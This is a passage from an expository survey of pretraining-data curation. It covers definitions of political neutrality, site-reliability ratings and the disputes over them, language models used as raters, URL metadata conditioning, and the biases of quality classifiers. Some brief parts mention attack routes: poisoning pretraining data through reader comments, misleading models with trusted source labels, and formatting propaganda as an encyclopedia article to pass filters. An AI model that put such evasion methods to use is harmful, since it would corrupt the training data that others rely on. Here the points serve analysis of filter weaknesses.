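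Fisher and colleagues also give the reply of another philosopher, Joseph Raz, that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A judge who can't be perfectly impartial can still refuse bribes. Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for AI systems to come closer to neutrality, including declining to answer, presenting all reasonable views, labelling an answer's bias, and having many systems with different leanings.

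A developer could try to make a corpus more neutral by removing political text, including every reasonable position, labeling slanted documents, or publishing several corpora with different mixes. The first two conflict, because removing political text leaves no positions to balance. Judging whether one corpus is closer to neutral than another requires a standard of neutrality. If 90% of the public supports a policy, changing the text about it from 90% in favor to 60% in favor brings the corpus closer to equal space for both sides but further from public opinion.

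Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality may be possible if it means only that the justification for a decision doesn't assume one way of life is better than another, and if people accept that this idea rests on values such as tolerance. A developer could meet that test by publishing the selection rules and giving reasons that both sides could accept, even if the resulting corpus leaned toward one side.

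### Neutrality as balanced approval

Stray and colleagues let the opposing groups themselves define neutrality. For an answer $y$ to a disputed question, let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval from people on each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method first keeps only the answers on the Pareto frontier, the set in which no answer could be swapped for another that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Among these, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap:

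$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The frontier $\mathcal{P}$ is meant to exclude answers that both sides dislike equally. A refusal to discuss abortion might score 0.3 with everyone, but it would not be on the frontier if a thoughtful answer scored 0.6 with everyone.

The team tested the definition on answers from AI models, not on training documents. They chose 20 disputed issues in US politics, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty, and took 200 questions from Reddit posts. For each question they generated eight answers: one from each of five models with minimal instructions, two that each argued for one side, and one that gave each side a short paragraph. They had 7,434 Americans state their positions on the issues and rate the answers.

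| Type of answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 with minimal instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 with minimal instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-paragraph answer was the most neutral of the eight on 60% of the issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that agreed with them. The gap was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where approval from the conservative side was 26% lower.

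This definition has two advantages over a left-right score. It sets the sides separately for each issue, so it doesn't need a single political axis. It also replaces an expert's opinion of what is fair with a measurement others can repeat. But it still requires a choice between standards. Equal approval gives a small group the same weight as a large one, and Stray and colleagues mention that one could instead require approval in proportion to each side's size.

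The test would be difficult to apply to a corpus instead of answers. Nobody can read a whole corpus, so people would have to rate individual documents. Partisan documents would score like the one-sided answers in the table, and a developer who kept only documents with equal approval would discard them, even if the two sides' documents balanced each other. The corpus would then lose arguments written by the people who believe them. That would be an odd result for a definition that draws on John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views in their most persuasive form. Asking raters to judge a mixed bundle of documents about one issue would come closer to testing the collection, although the result would depend on which documents were included.

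Approval also doesn't measure accuracy. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of values, such as carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. On a factual question where one side is mistaken, the answer with the most equal approval could be one that avoids stating the facts. They suggest that the need to satisfy critics on both sides would encourage accurate answers, but their study didn't test this.

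## How is the reliability of sources scored across the web?

A single rating for a website covers all its pages, whereas fact-checkers have to check each document separately. Rating sites can save a lot of work because a few sites supply much of a corpus. Gao, Wettig and colleagues found in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) that the most common 0.2% of web addresses supply about 42% of the text in DCLM, a filtered web corpus. However, developers who rely on site ratings will misjudge some pages, because good sites have some inaccurate pages and bad sites have some accurate ones.

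### Ratings by journalists and volunteers

Trained journalists at NewsGuard, a US company founded in 2018, score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. These include whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and discloses its owner. According to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), each rating comes with an explanation and the publisher's comments. The company first sold its ratings mainly to advertisers. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that in February 2023 the company also began offering them to AI companies in a machine-readable format.

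Media Bias/Fact Check rates sites as high, medium or low credibility. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria as factual accuracy, bias, and traffic and longevity.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources. Each entry summarizes past arguments about whether Wikipedia articles should cite the source and gives a verdict, ranging from generally reliable to generally unreliable or worse. Sources are listed because editors have argued about them, so a source missing from the list could be good or bad.

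These ratings all mix accuracy with other qualities, so a developer who uses them isn't measuring source reliability alone. NewsGuard gives credit for transparency, so a site can earn points for disclosing its owner even if it gets its facts wrong. Media Bias/Fact Check counts slant against a site, which lowers the credibility rating of an accurate but one-sided magazine. It also counts traffic and age, which puts a careful new site with few readers at a disadvantage.

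### Agreement and coverage

Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard agree fairly well overall, but they can still disagree widely about particular outlets. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) report in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* that Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two in 2023. Yet Media Bias/Fact Check gives Fox News low credibility, while NewsGuard puts it on the default list of sites it considers suitable for advertisers. A developer who dropped every low-credibility site would exclude Fox News using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings but might well keep it using NewsGuard's.

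Coverage is a bigger problem. Lin and colleagues also combined six sets of expert ratings into a single score for 11,520 sites, one of the largest collections of its kind. Monthly web graphs built from Common Crawl contain between 45 and 51 million sites, even excluding those with very few links, so the experts have rated at most about one site in 4,000. The rated sites probably account for a larger share of the text, since large news publishers have many pages. But the experts rate mostly news sites, and a web corpus also contains forums, shops, hobby blogs and company pages that nobody has rated.

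### Charges of political bias

Conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-wing outlets. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. Sibarium objected in the conservative Washington Free Beacon that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that several right-leaning outlets outscore comparable left-leaning ones. It says, for example, that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. NewsGuard has also had complaints from the left, including a defamation suit by the site Consortium News that a court dismissed. In a separate court complaint, NewsGuard (2026) attributes the low rating of the conservative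 outlet Newsmax to failures of basic journalistic practice.

Three pairs chosen by the company do little to show that its ratings are fair. A gap between the average scores of left and right outlets would also be weak evidence of bias, because the outlets may differ in accuracy. A better test would be to check random claims from outlets on both sides and see whether outlets with the same share of errors receive the same rating. Agreement between NewsGuard and other raters can't replace this test, since they could all have the same bias.

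The scoring method, rather than politics, might explain the ratings behind the objection about Chinese propaganda. A points system can give a government mouthpiece a respectable total if it discloses its owner, labels its advertising and names its authors. In that case, the raters would not have shown favoritism, but there would be good reason not to treat the total as a measure of accuracy.

The FTC demanded NewsGuard's records about its media ratings in May 2025, and NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the demand unconstitutional retaliation. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC dropped the demand in April 2026, saying that settlements with three advertising companies had made the records unnecessary. The settlements bar those companies from using judgments of accuracy or journalistic standards to decide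 where advertisers' money goes, unless the advertiser explicitly asks. A judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm it had suffered. The case concerns free speech and advertising, so its outcome won't determine whether the ratings are accurate.

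### Scoring sites by their facts or their links

Since people can't rate tens of millions of sites, researchers have tried to predict the ratings or replace them. In 2015, researchers at Google proposed an early method called Knowledge-Based Trust. Their software extracted simple facts from web pages, such as a person's nationality, and estimated how often each page was right by comparing its facts with those from other pages and an existing database. A wrong fact could come from the page or from the extraction software, so the method estimated both kinds of error together. The team applied it to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. Popular gossip sites tended to score poorly, which showed that popular sites can be inaccurate. But the method had few facts to check on pages of opinion, or on any subject that can't be reduced to short, verifiable statements.

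More recent work predicts human ratings from a site's text and its links to other sites. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest public dataset for this, and uses Common Crawl to build a monthly graph of the web.

1. Software went through about 90,000 archive files per month and extracted the links. Each web domain became a point in the graph, and each link from one domain's pages to another domain became a connection.
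2. The team removed domains with fewer than three connections, and any that this left isolated.
3. They collected the text of the remaining sites from the same archives and turned it into embeddings.

The analysis covers three monthly web graphs from October to December 2024, around the US presidential election. The November graph has 50.7 million domains and 1.2 billion links. Links change much faster than domains. 49% of all domains appear in all three months, but only 19% of links do.

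The task was to predict the combined expert score, which runs from 0 to 1, for sites the model had not seen in training. To test links alone, the team gave every site random numbers as a starting description. A graph attention network then repeatedly updated each site's numbers with a weighted mix of its neighbors' and learned which neighbors to weight most. This can work if reliable sites tend to link to one another. Looking three links away worked better than looking only at direct neighbors. For text alone, a small neural network predicted the score from the site's embedding. The team then joined the two descriptions, and finally averaged them over the three months.

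The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual scores for December, along with the largest gap for any site.

| Information used | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the average score) | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| Site's name, rated by GPT-5 mini | 0.162 | 0.765 |
| Site's name and a web search, rated by GPT-5 mini | 0.158 | 0.719 |
| Links | 0.128 | 0.763 |
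| Text | 0.118 | 0.506 |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 |

Most of the improvement comes from the text, which cuts the error by 0.049 compared with predicting the average. Adding links cuts it by another 0.007, and adding the extra months by 0.004. The small gain from the extra months may come from having more data on each site, although Kondrup and colleagues conclude that modeling change over time matters. Their best model averaged the three months together, which discards the order of events, and a version that kept the months separate did slightly worse (0.109).

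An average error of 0.107 would be good enough to sort sites into rough groups, but it is too large for a strict cutoff because many sites near the cutoff would fall on the wrong side. For some sites, even the best model's score is off by about half the scale.

The team also trained models to sort sites into credible and not credible, and reached 85% accuracy using links, text and all three months. This figure mostly measures how well the models detect phishing rather than how well they judge journalism, because about 650,000 of the 662,575 labeled sites come from lists of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, and their legitimate counterparts. A model trained only on the sites labeled for misinformation got 47% of the full test set right, less than the 53% it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. Detecting scams and judging news are evidently different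 tasks, even though both are called measuring "credibility".

The links-only model also went out of date quickly. Trained on November's graph, it classified 74% of sites correctly that month and 54% in December. A model that used both links and text fell only from 82% to 79%.

All these tests use sites that somebody had already chosen to label. Experts choose prominent or controversial news sites, so the error on an ordinary gardening blog could be much larger. For many ordinary sites, it isn't clear what the correct score would be.

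### Judging a site by its articles

Links can't be used to rate a new site that nobody links to yet. Eldifrawi and colleagues tried to rate sites from their articles alone, without the site's name. They chose 300 sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, 100 from each credibility tier, and collected 25,141 articles.

An open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each article in four ways. It compared the article with Google search results to decide whether it was factual, mixed or misleading, and it looked for propaganda, political bias and deceptive headlines. Recent articles counted for more. If a site's newest article is from year $y_r$, an article from year $y_i$ has the weight

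$$w_i = \frac{1}{y_r - y_i + 1}$$

so one from the latest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from nine years earlier counts a tenth. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the weighted shares, then assigned the site to a tier.

This method placed 88% of sites in the same tier as Media Bias/Fact Check did, compared with 83% without the date weights. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, agreed on 59% when the team simply asked it to rate sites from up to five articles. The share of factual articles had the most influence on the tree's ratings, followed by the share free of propaganda, while page design had none.

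On 60 sites with articles published after Llama 3.3's release, agreement was 92%. With so few sites, the true figure could plausibly be from 82% to 96%, but the result suggests that the model wasn't relying only on memorized reputations of the sites.

The mistakes came from sites with few articles. One site had five, four from 2016 and one from 2025, so the 2025 article carried 71% of the weight. The model misjudged that article, which moved the site up a tier. The dataset contained only one Fox News article, which was factual and neutral, so the method rated the site's credibility as high instead of the expected low. The team found no errors among sites with at least eight articles. Scoring eight articles for each of 45 million sites would require four judgments and a web search for each of 360 million articles, so the method is more practical for a shortlist than for a whole crawl.

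The method also aims to match Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so it would copy any bias in them.

### Language models as raters

Asking a language model to rate a site is much cheaper. Loru and colleagues compared NewsGuard's ratings with those of three models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B. They started with 7,715 English-language news sites, half of which NewsGuard rates as reliable, and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text on their homepages. Each model classified each site as reliable or unreliable from its homepage, without a definition of either word.

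The models recognized between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse with reliable sites. GPT-4o mini labeled 33% of the reliable news sites in the sample unreliable, so a developer who followed its advice would discard them. The models agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check more than 90% of the time on sites it put in its top or bottom tier, but they called many of the sites it rated medium unreliable, from about half for Gemini to 75% for GPT-4o mini.

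All three models were much more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right. The words they picked out from the homepages of sites they rated unreliable included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while "local news" was typical of reliable ones. This suggests they judged partly by topic and vocabulary. A homepage also reveals little about how a newsroom corrects its mistakes, which is part of what NewsGuard grades. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. But a developer who replaced NewsGuard with models like these to avoid its alleged bias against conservatives would have had a rater that was harder on conservative sites.

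Eldifrawi and colleagues summarize an audit in which Yang and Menczer asked nine language models to rate sites from their names alone. The larger models tended to refuse to rate little-known sites, while the smaller models made more mistakes. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only at about 0.50 with experts' ratings, so averaging several models' answers would leave most of the error in place.

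Kondrup and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5 mini. It gave no rating for about 20% of the sites with expert scores and 40% of those in the larger set, almost always because it had too little information about them. With a web search, the share of sites left unrated fell to about 5%.

Refusing to rate an obscure site is sensible, but a filtering program still has to decide whether to keep it. If the program keeps only sites with a good rating, it treats obscurity as a sign of low credibility. Favoring sites with more traffic has a similar effect, as does dropping sites with few links before scoring. Small publishers, local groups and writers in less common languages would probably lose the most text, and the corpus could become less diverse without becoming more accurate.

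### Dropping, down-weighting or labeling

The simplest way for a developer to use site ratings is to drop every site below some score. This also removes the accurate pages on those sites, and perhaps most of the text in favor of some position, so viewpoint diversity can fall.

Down-weighting keeps some of that text but samples it less often. If low-rated sites supply 40% of a corpus and the developer samples their pages at a quarter of the normal rate, their share falls to $0.1 / (0.6 + 0.1)$, or about 14%. The developer has to choose the rate, and no rating system specifies what it should be.

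The remaining option is to keep the text and show the model its source. Developers normally remove web addresses before training. As *The SMeL Test* (2025) explains, a model then has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style, and a polished hoax can have the same style as a careful report. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping source information when training on news, and attributes much of that benefit to the web address, which can reveal the country and the outlet.

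Gao and colleagues tested this on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model could use the address to predict the text but did not have to predict the address. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the finished model would work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens.

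Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving in training data. Their model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But the scores differed little when both models had trained on 100 billion tokens. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8% and the ordinary model 46.7%. Without examples, the gap was 0.2 points. Fan and colleagues also tried the two-stage method that Gao and colleagues had used, but it gave no improvement in their setup.

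The experiments don't show that the models had learned to trust good sources. Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, so that all pages from one site had the same meaningless label, and the benchmark average was still 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6%. The benefit apparently comes from marking which documents belong together, whatever label is used.

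Labels that aren't about sources can also speed up training. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) labeled each page with a detailed score for educational value, and the model again matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens. A coarse version of the score didn't help, and combining the detailed score with the page's web address gave no lasting gain over ordinary training.

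The benchmarks would not show which sources a model trusts, because they test general knowledge and common sense rather than how it chooses between conflicting sources. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that a model might learn to give more weight to useful groups of documents. This could happen even with random labels, since the model might learn that pages marked with one string contain many facts. The researchers also suggest that the model may only organize the text better, without learning anything about its quality.

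Putting a web address in front of a question affects a trained model's answers. On one set of common-sense questions, the model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also had an effect. One that sounded like a quiz site raised the score by about 6 points, although a nonexistent site has no record of accuracy. The model had probably learned what kind of text tends to follow each kind of name.

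A direct test would be to train a model on sites that contradict one another, then ask it about the disputed facts without giving any web address. If the model had learned to trust the more reliable sites, it should give their version even when the less reliable sites repeat their own version more often.

A model that learns to trust a label can also be misled by it. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which a high score always marked the right option. When they moved the mark to a wrong option, the models chose it on 97% to 100% of the questions in one test set. The task was narrow, and the mark was perfectly reliable during training, which web addresses in pretraining are not. Still, a model trained with very dependable source labels might believe a false statement because someone put a trusted name on it.

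Even a perfect rating of a site's publisher would not cover all the text on the site, because its pages also carry third-party material such as reader comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found reader comments on 3.4% of sampled pages.

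## What do quality classifiers select for?

Experts have rated only a tiny share of websites, so developers who want better text usually score each document with a small model called a quality classifier and drop the low-scoring ones before training. The classifier only learns to recognize text like the examples its developers chose, so the text it keeps is not necessarily more accurate or better written. The usual procedure does not include checking claims or counting viewpoints.

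### From a reference set to a score

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how this kind of filtering works.

1. Developers choose a reference set, a small collection of documents that they consider good. The much larger collection of web text that they want to filter is the pool.
2. An embedding model that is fast enough to process the whole pool embeds each document.
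3. The developers take equally many documents from the reference set and the pool, and train a classifier to tell which of the two each document came from.
4. The classifier gives every document in the pool a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the document came from the reference set.
5. The developers keep the top-scoring fraction of the pool, such as the top 10%.

Step 3 uses pages from the pool as the bad examples, however good they are, without anyone having labeled them as bad.

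An early example is the filter OpenAI built for its 2020 model GPT-3. Its reference set combined Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages. The BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post supplied the most documents, and 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the total.

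The classifier that filters DCLM, a web corpus from 2024, uses two collections of questions and answers. OpenHermes contains language models' responses to instructions, and ELI5 contains Reddit users' explanations in simple terms. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), DCLM's developers chose this kind of classifier because it led to higher scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

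FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, uses a prompt instead of a reference set. A large language model graded a sample of pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, and a model with only 110 million parameters learned to reproduce the grades (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*). The usual cutoff for keeping a page is 3.

These two filters still shape new corpora. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. The web text comes mainly from DCLM and from FineWeb-Edu pages that score at least 3, and the developers added no quality classifier of their own. They also left in near-copies across the two sources, so a page that both filters keep can appear twice in the mix. *From Data to Device* (2026) adapts the FineWeb-Edu method to German.

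Su, Kong and colleagues report in *Nemotron-CC* that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu achieved their benchmark gains with quality filters that removed 90% of the data. The Nemotron-CC corpus combines several classifiers to keep more.

### What an ideal classifier would measure

Suppose that documents like $x$ make up a share $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ of the reference set and a share $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ of the pool. The classifier learns from equally many documents of each kind, so by Bayes' rule the probability that $x$ came from the reference set is

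$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{pool}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + 1}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}$$

A perfect classifier would give this score. The likelihood ratio $r$ compares how common such documents are in the two collections. The score rises with $r$, so keeping the highest-scoring documents means keeping those with the highest ratios.

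Three invented types of document show what follows from this.

| Type | Share of reference set | Share of pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.67 |

Type A is four times as common as type B in the reference set, but B gets a much higher score because it is so rare in the pool. Type A might be short news reports, and type B might be worked solutions to physics problems. The filter would keep the physics solutions and drop the news reports, even though the news reports are more typical of the text that the developers called good.

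The score also depends on the pool. If type A made up 0.004 of a different crawl, its ratio would be 5 and its score 0.83, the same as B's. Two developers who use the same reference set but different crawls can therefore get different scores for the same page.

The filter also doesn't reproduce the mix of the reference set. It removes everything below the cutoff and leaves the rest in its original proportions. With a cutoff of 0.5, types B and C both remain, and C is still five times as common as B, as it was in the pool. In the reference set, C is only twice as common.

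### The Apple and Oxford experiments

Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford tested what these filters do in practice. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using reference sets including DCLM's pair, a collection of AI-written answers called OpenOrca, KnowledgePile, and a set of mathematical web pages. For each reference set, they kept various fractions of the collection and trained models with 350 million parameters on what remained. Other tests used models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so all the models were very small by current standards.

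Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. With the mathematical reference set, however, accuracy fell once the filter became too strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialized. Accuracy was highest when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

As the filter became stricter, the models' prediction loss on the reference set (a measure of how badly they predict its text) first fell and then rose for every reference set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, strict filtering could produce a model that predicted the reference set worse than one trained on the unfiltered pool. If the filters worked by finding text like the reference set, the loss should have kept falling.

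In theory, the loss on the reference set is the sum of two parts:

$$H(\text{ref}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{ref} \,\|\, \text{filtered})$$

The first is the entropy of the reference set, which filtering can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the filtered text is from the reference set. A rising loss therefore means the filtered text has moved away from the reference set. The formula assumes the model reproduces its training data perfectly, which a small model doesn't, so the U-shaped loss is good evidence of divergence but not proof.

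To find the cause, the team sorted the documents in KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top group and made predictions of the bottom group much worse. The bottom group contains the reference documents that look most like ordinary web pages, such as type A in the example, and the filter removes pages like them. The top group was also closer to ARC-Easy, which explains how benchmark accuracy could rise while predictions of the whole reference set got worse.

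The team then tried importance sampling, which, unlike the classifier, aims to match the mix of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on data selected this way predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but had lower benchmark accuracy.

Nait Saada and colleagues report that a model trained on filtered text can be more accurate than one trained on the reference set itself (53.8% against 50.1%). The reference set in that test was the top 20% of the web pool according to an OpenOrca classifier. The team then used those pages as the reference set for a second classifier and trained a model on the top 1% of its selections. The test shows that filtering twice, and more strictly, can beat filtering once, but not that web pages can beat a hand-picked collection.

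The team also examined whether the score captures quality in any general sense. They proposed a property called data-conditioning. Clean text is better conditioned than messy text if a model trained on the clean text is at least as good at predicting messy text as a model trained on the messy text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{messy}}) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{messy}}, D_{\text{messy}})$$

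A model trained on clean text can predict another kind of text better than a model trained on that kind, because clean text is easier to learn from. This could not happen with perfect training, since the best way to learn to predict a kind of text would then be to train on it.

The researchers made an artificial quality scale by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents. Training on collections with fewer shuffled documents mostly helped models predict collections with more. When the researchers repeated the test with documents grouped by an OpenOrca classifier's scores, they found no such order. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% itself, perhaps because the middling documents were more varied.

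A filter can fail this test and still be useful, since the test concerns only how efficiently a model learns. But if a model learns more about top-graded text by training on other text, it is hard to see how the score could measure general quality. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that developers should see them only as a way to align a corpus with benchmarks.

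### Length, style and exam questions

A classifier can use any feature that separates its reference set from the pool, including features unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier that Nait Saada and colleagues trained on them scored short documents higher. This bias disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the web pages used in training.

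Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and found that length had the opposite effect. Among opinion articles from school newspapers, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 points out of 100. Two measures of the same construct should not change in opposite directions as length increases, so these scores have poor convergent validity.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average scores from two similar classifiers rose by more than 0.4. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing. Some of this increase may be deserved, because a well-organized page is easier to learn from. But it also means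 that someone could get propaganda through the filter by formatting it like an encyclopedia article.

Part of the problem comes from the language model that supplied the grades. People who graded 100 pages by the same criteria gave scores that were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

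Filters also select text that looks like exam questions. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that DCLM's classifier ranked every sampled question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in the top 5% of documents. Copies of such questions sometimes leak onto the web. A filter that keeps the top 10% of pages would keep all of them, making their share of the corpus ten times as large. Some of the benchmark gain from filtering could therefore come from models having seen the questions, although the ranking doesn't show how large that effect is.

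### Whose text the filters remove

School newspapers are a useful test of bias because they are all the same kind of publication but come from very different places. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high schools and scored them with the rebuilt GPT-3 filter. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher.

Each effect was small. A school's average score was one point higher out of 100 if the urban share of its county's population was 14 percentage points higher, or if the share of local adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. Together, all the school and neighborhood characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools.

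The pattern could partly reflect better editing at schools with more money. But another test suggests that the filter measures writing quality poorly. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether to travel in a group averaged 0.05.

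*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied a much wider range of authors. The team used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who ran each site, then tested six quality filters and four programs that identify English text on another page from the same site. For the filters that give scores, they simulated a strict setting that kept about the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that dropped about the bottom 10%. If a page's topic had no effect on filtering, each filter would remove a similar share of pages from every topic.

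The GPT-3 filter's strict setting kept 27% of pages from news and media sites and 38% of pages by self-described correspondents. The lenient setting dropped 21% of pages from sites about homes and 33% of pages by home inspectors. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers act as topic filters. Two filters used the same Wikipedia reference set, but one was a classifier and the other measured perplexity, and their average scores for the 50 topics correlated at only 0.38.

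Nearly all the filters favored individuals' pages over organizations' pages, partly because organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. Place mattered more for the language filters. One of them removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, although an earlier check had identified all the pages as probably English. Some of the removed pages contained translations, and others had many local names that the software mistook for another language.

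Developers often add separate filters for hateful or sexual text, and these remove text about different people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to Common Crawl text that mentions people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They compared Western people with people they call post-colonial, who come from formerly colonized countries or from related minorities in the West. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

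| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference set | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference set | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

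The two harm filters removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men, and the two quality classifiers did the reverse. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize the effect on women. But quality classifiers remove so much more text that a developer who used both kinds would probably lose a larger share of the mentions of men.

A follow-up paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged slightly fewer of the sentences that mention transgender people (3.5%, compared with 5.7%). These percentages are high because the sample includes only flagged sentences, so they don't show how much of a whole corpus such lists remove.

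Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong on ordinary text. The students' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was also only 0.46.

Dialect can affect scores too. Of 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, 13 gave lower scores to web documents that software had labeled as African American Language than to those labeled as White Mainstream English. Documents labeled as African American Language make up about 0.03% of FineWeb but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that an educational classifier selected, so the filter seems to have made them about 30 times rarer.

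However, the labels are unreliable. Native speakers read documents from another corpus that the software had labeled as the dialect with at least 80% confidence, and found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the mislabeled documents were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter could reasonably reject. The FineWeb comparison is still a good model for an audit because it measures the same property before and after one filter.

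### Accuracy and political viewpoints

Quality classifiers show little sign of selecting for factual accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues used the GPT-3 filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and with so many articles, a large difference would have been obvious. The filter gave a score of 0.93 out of 1 to an article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death.

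This result is unsurprising, since false news reports are usually written in the same style as true ones. The result covers only one filter from 2020, and a source's reliability doesn't always show whether a particular article is accurate. A filter for educational value might do better if it favors textbooks over rumors, but a confident article about a false cure could also look educational.

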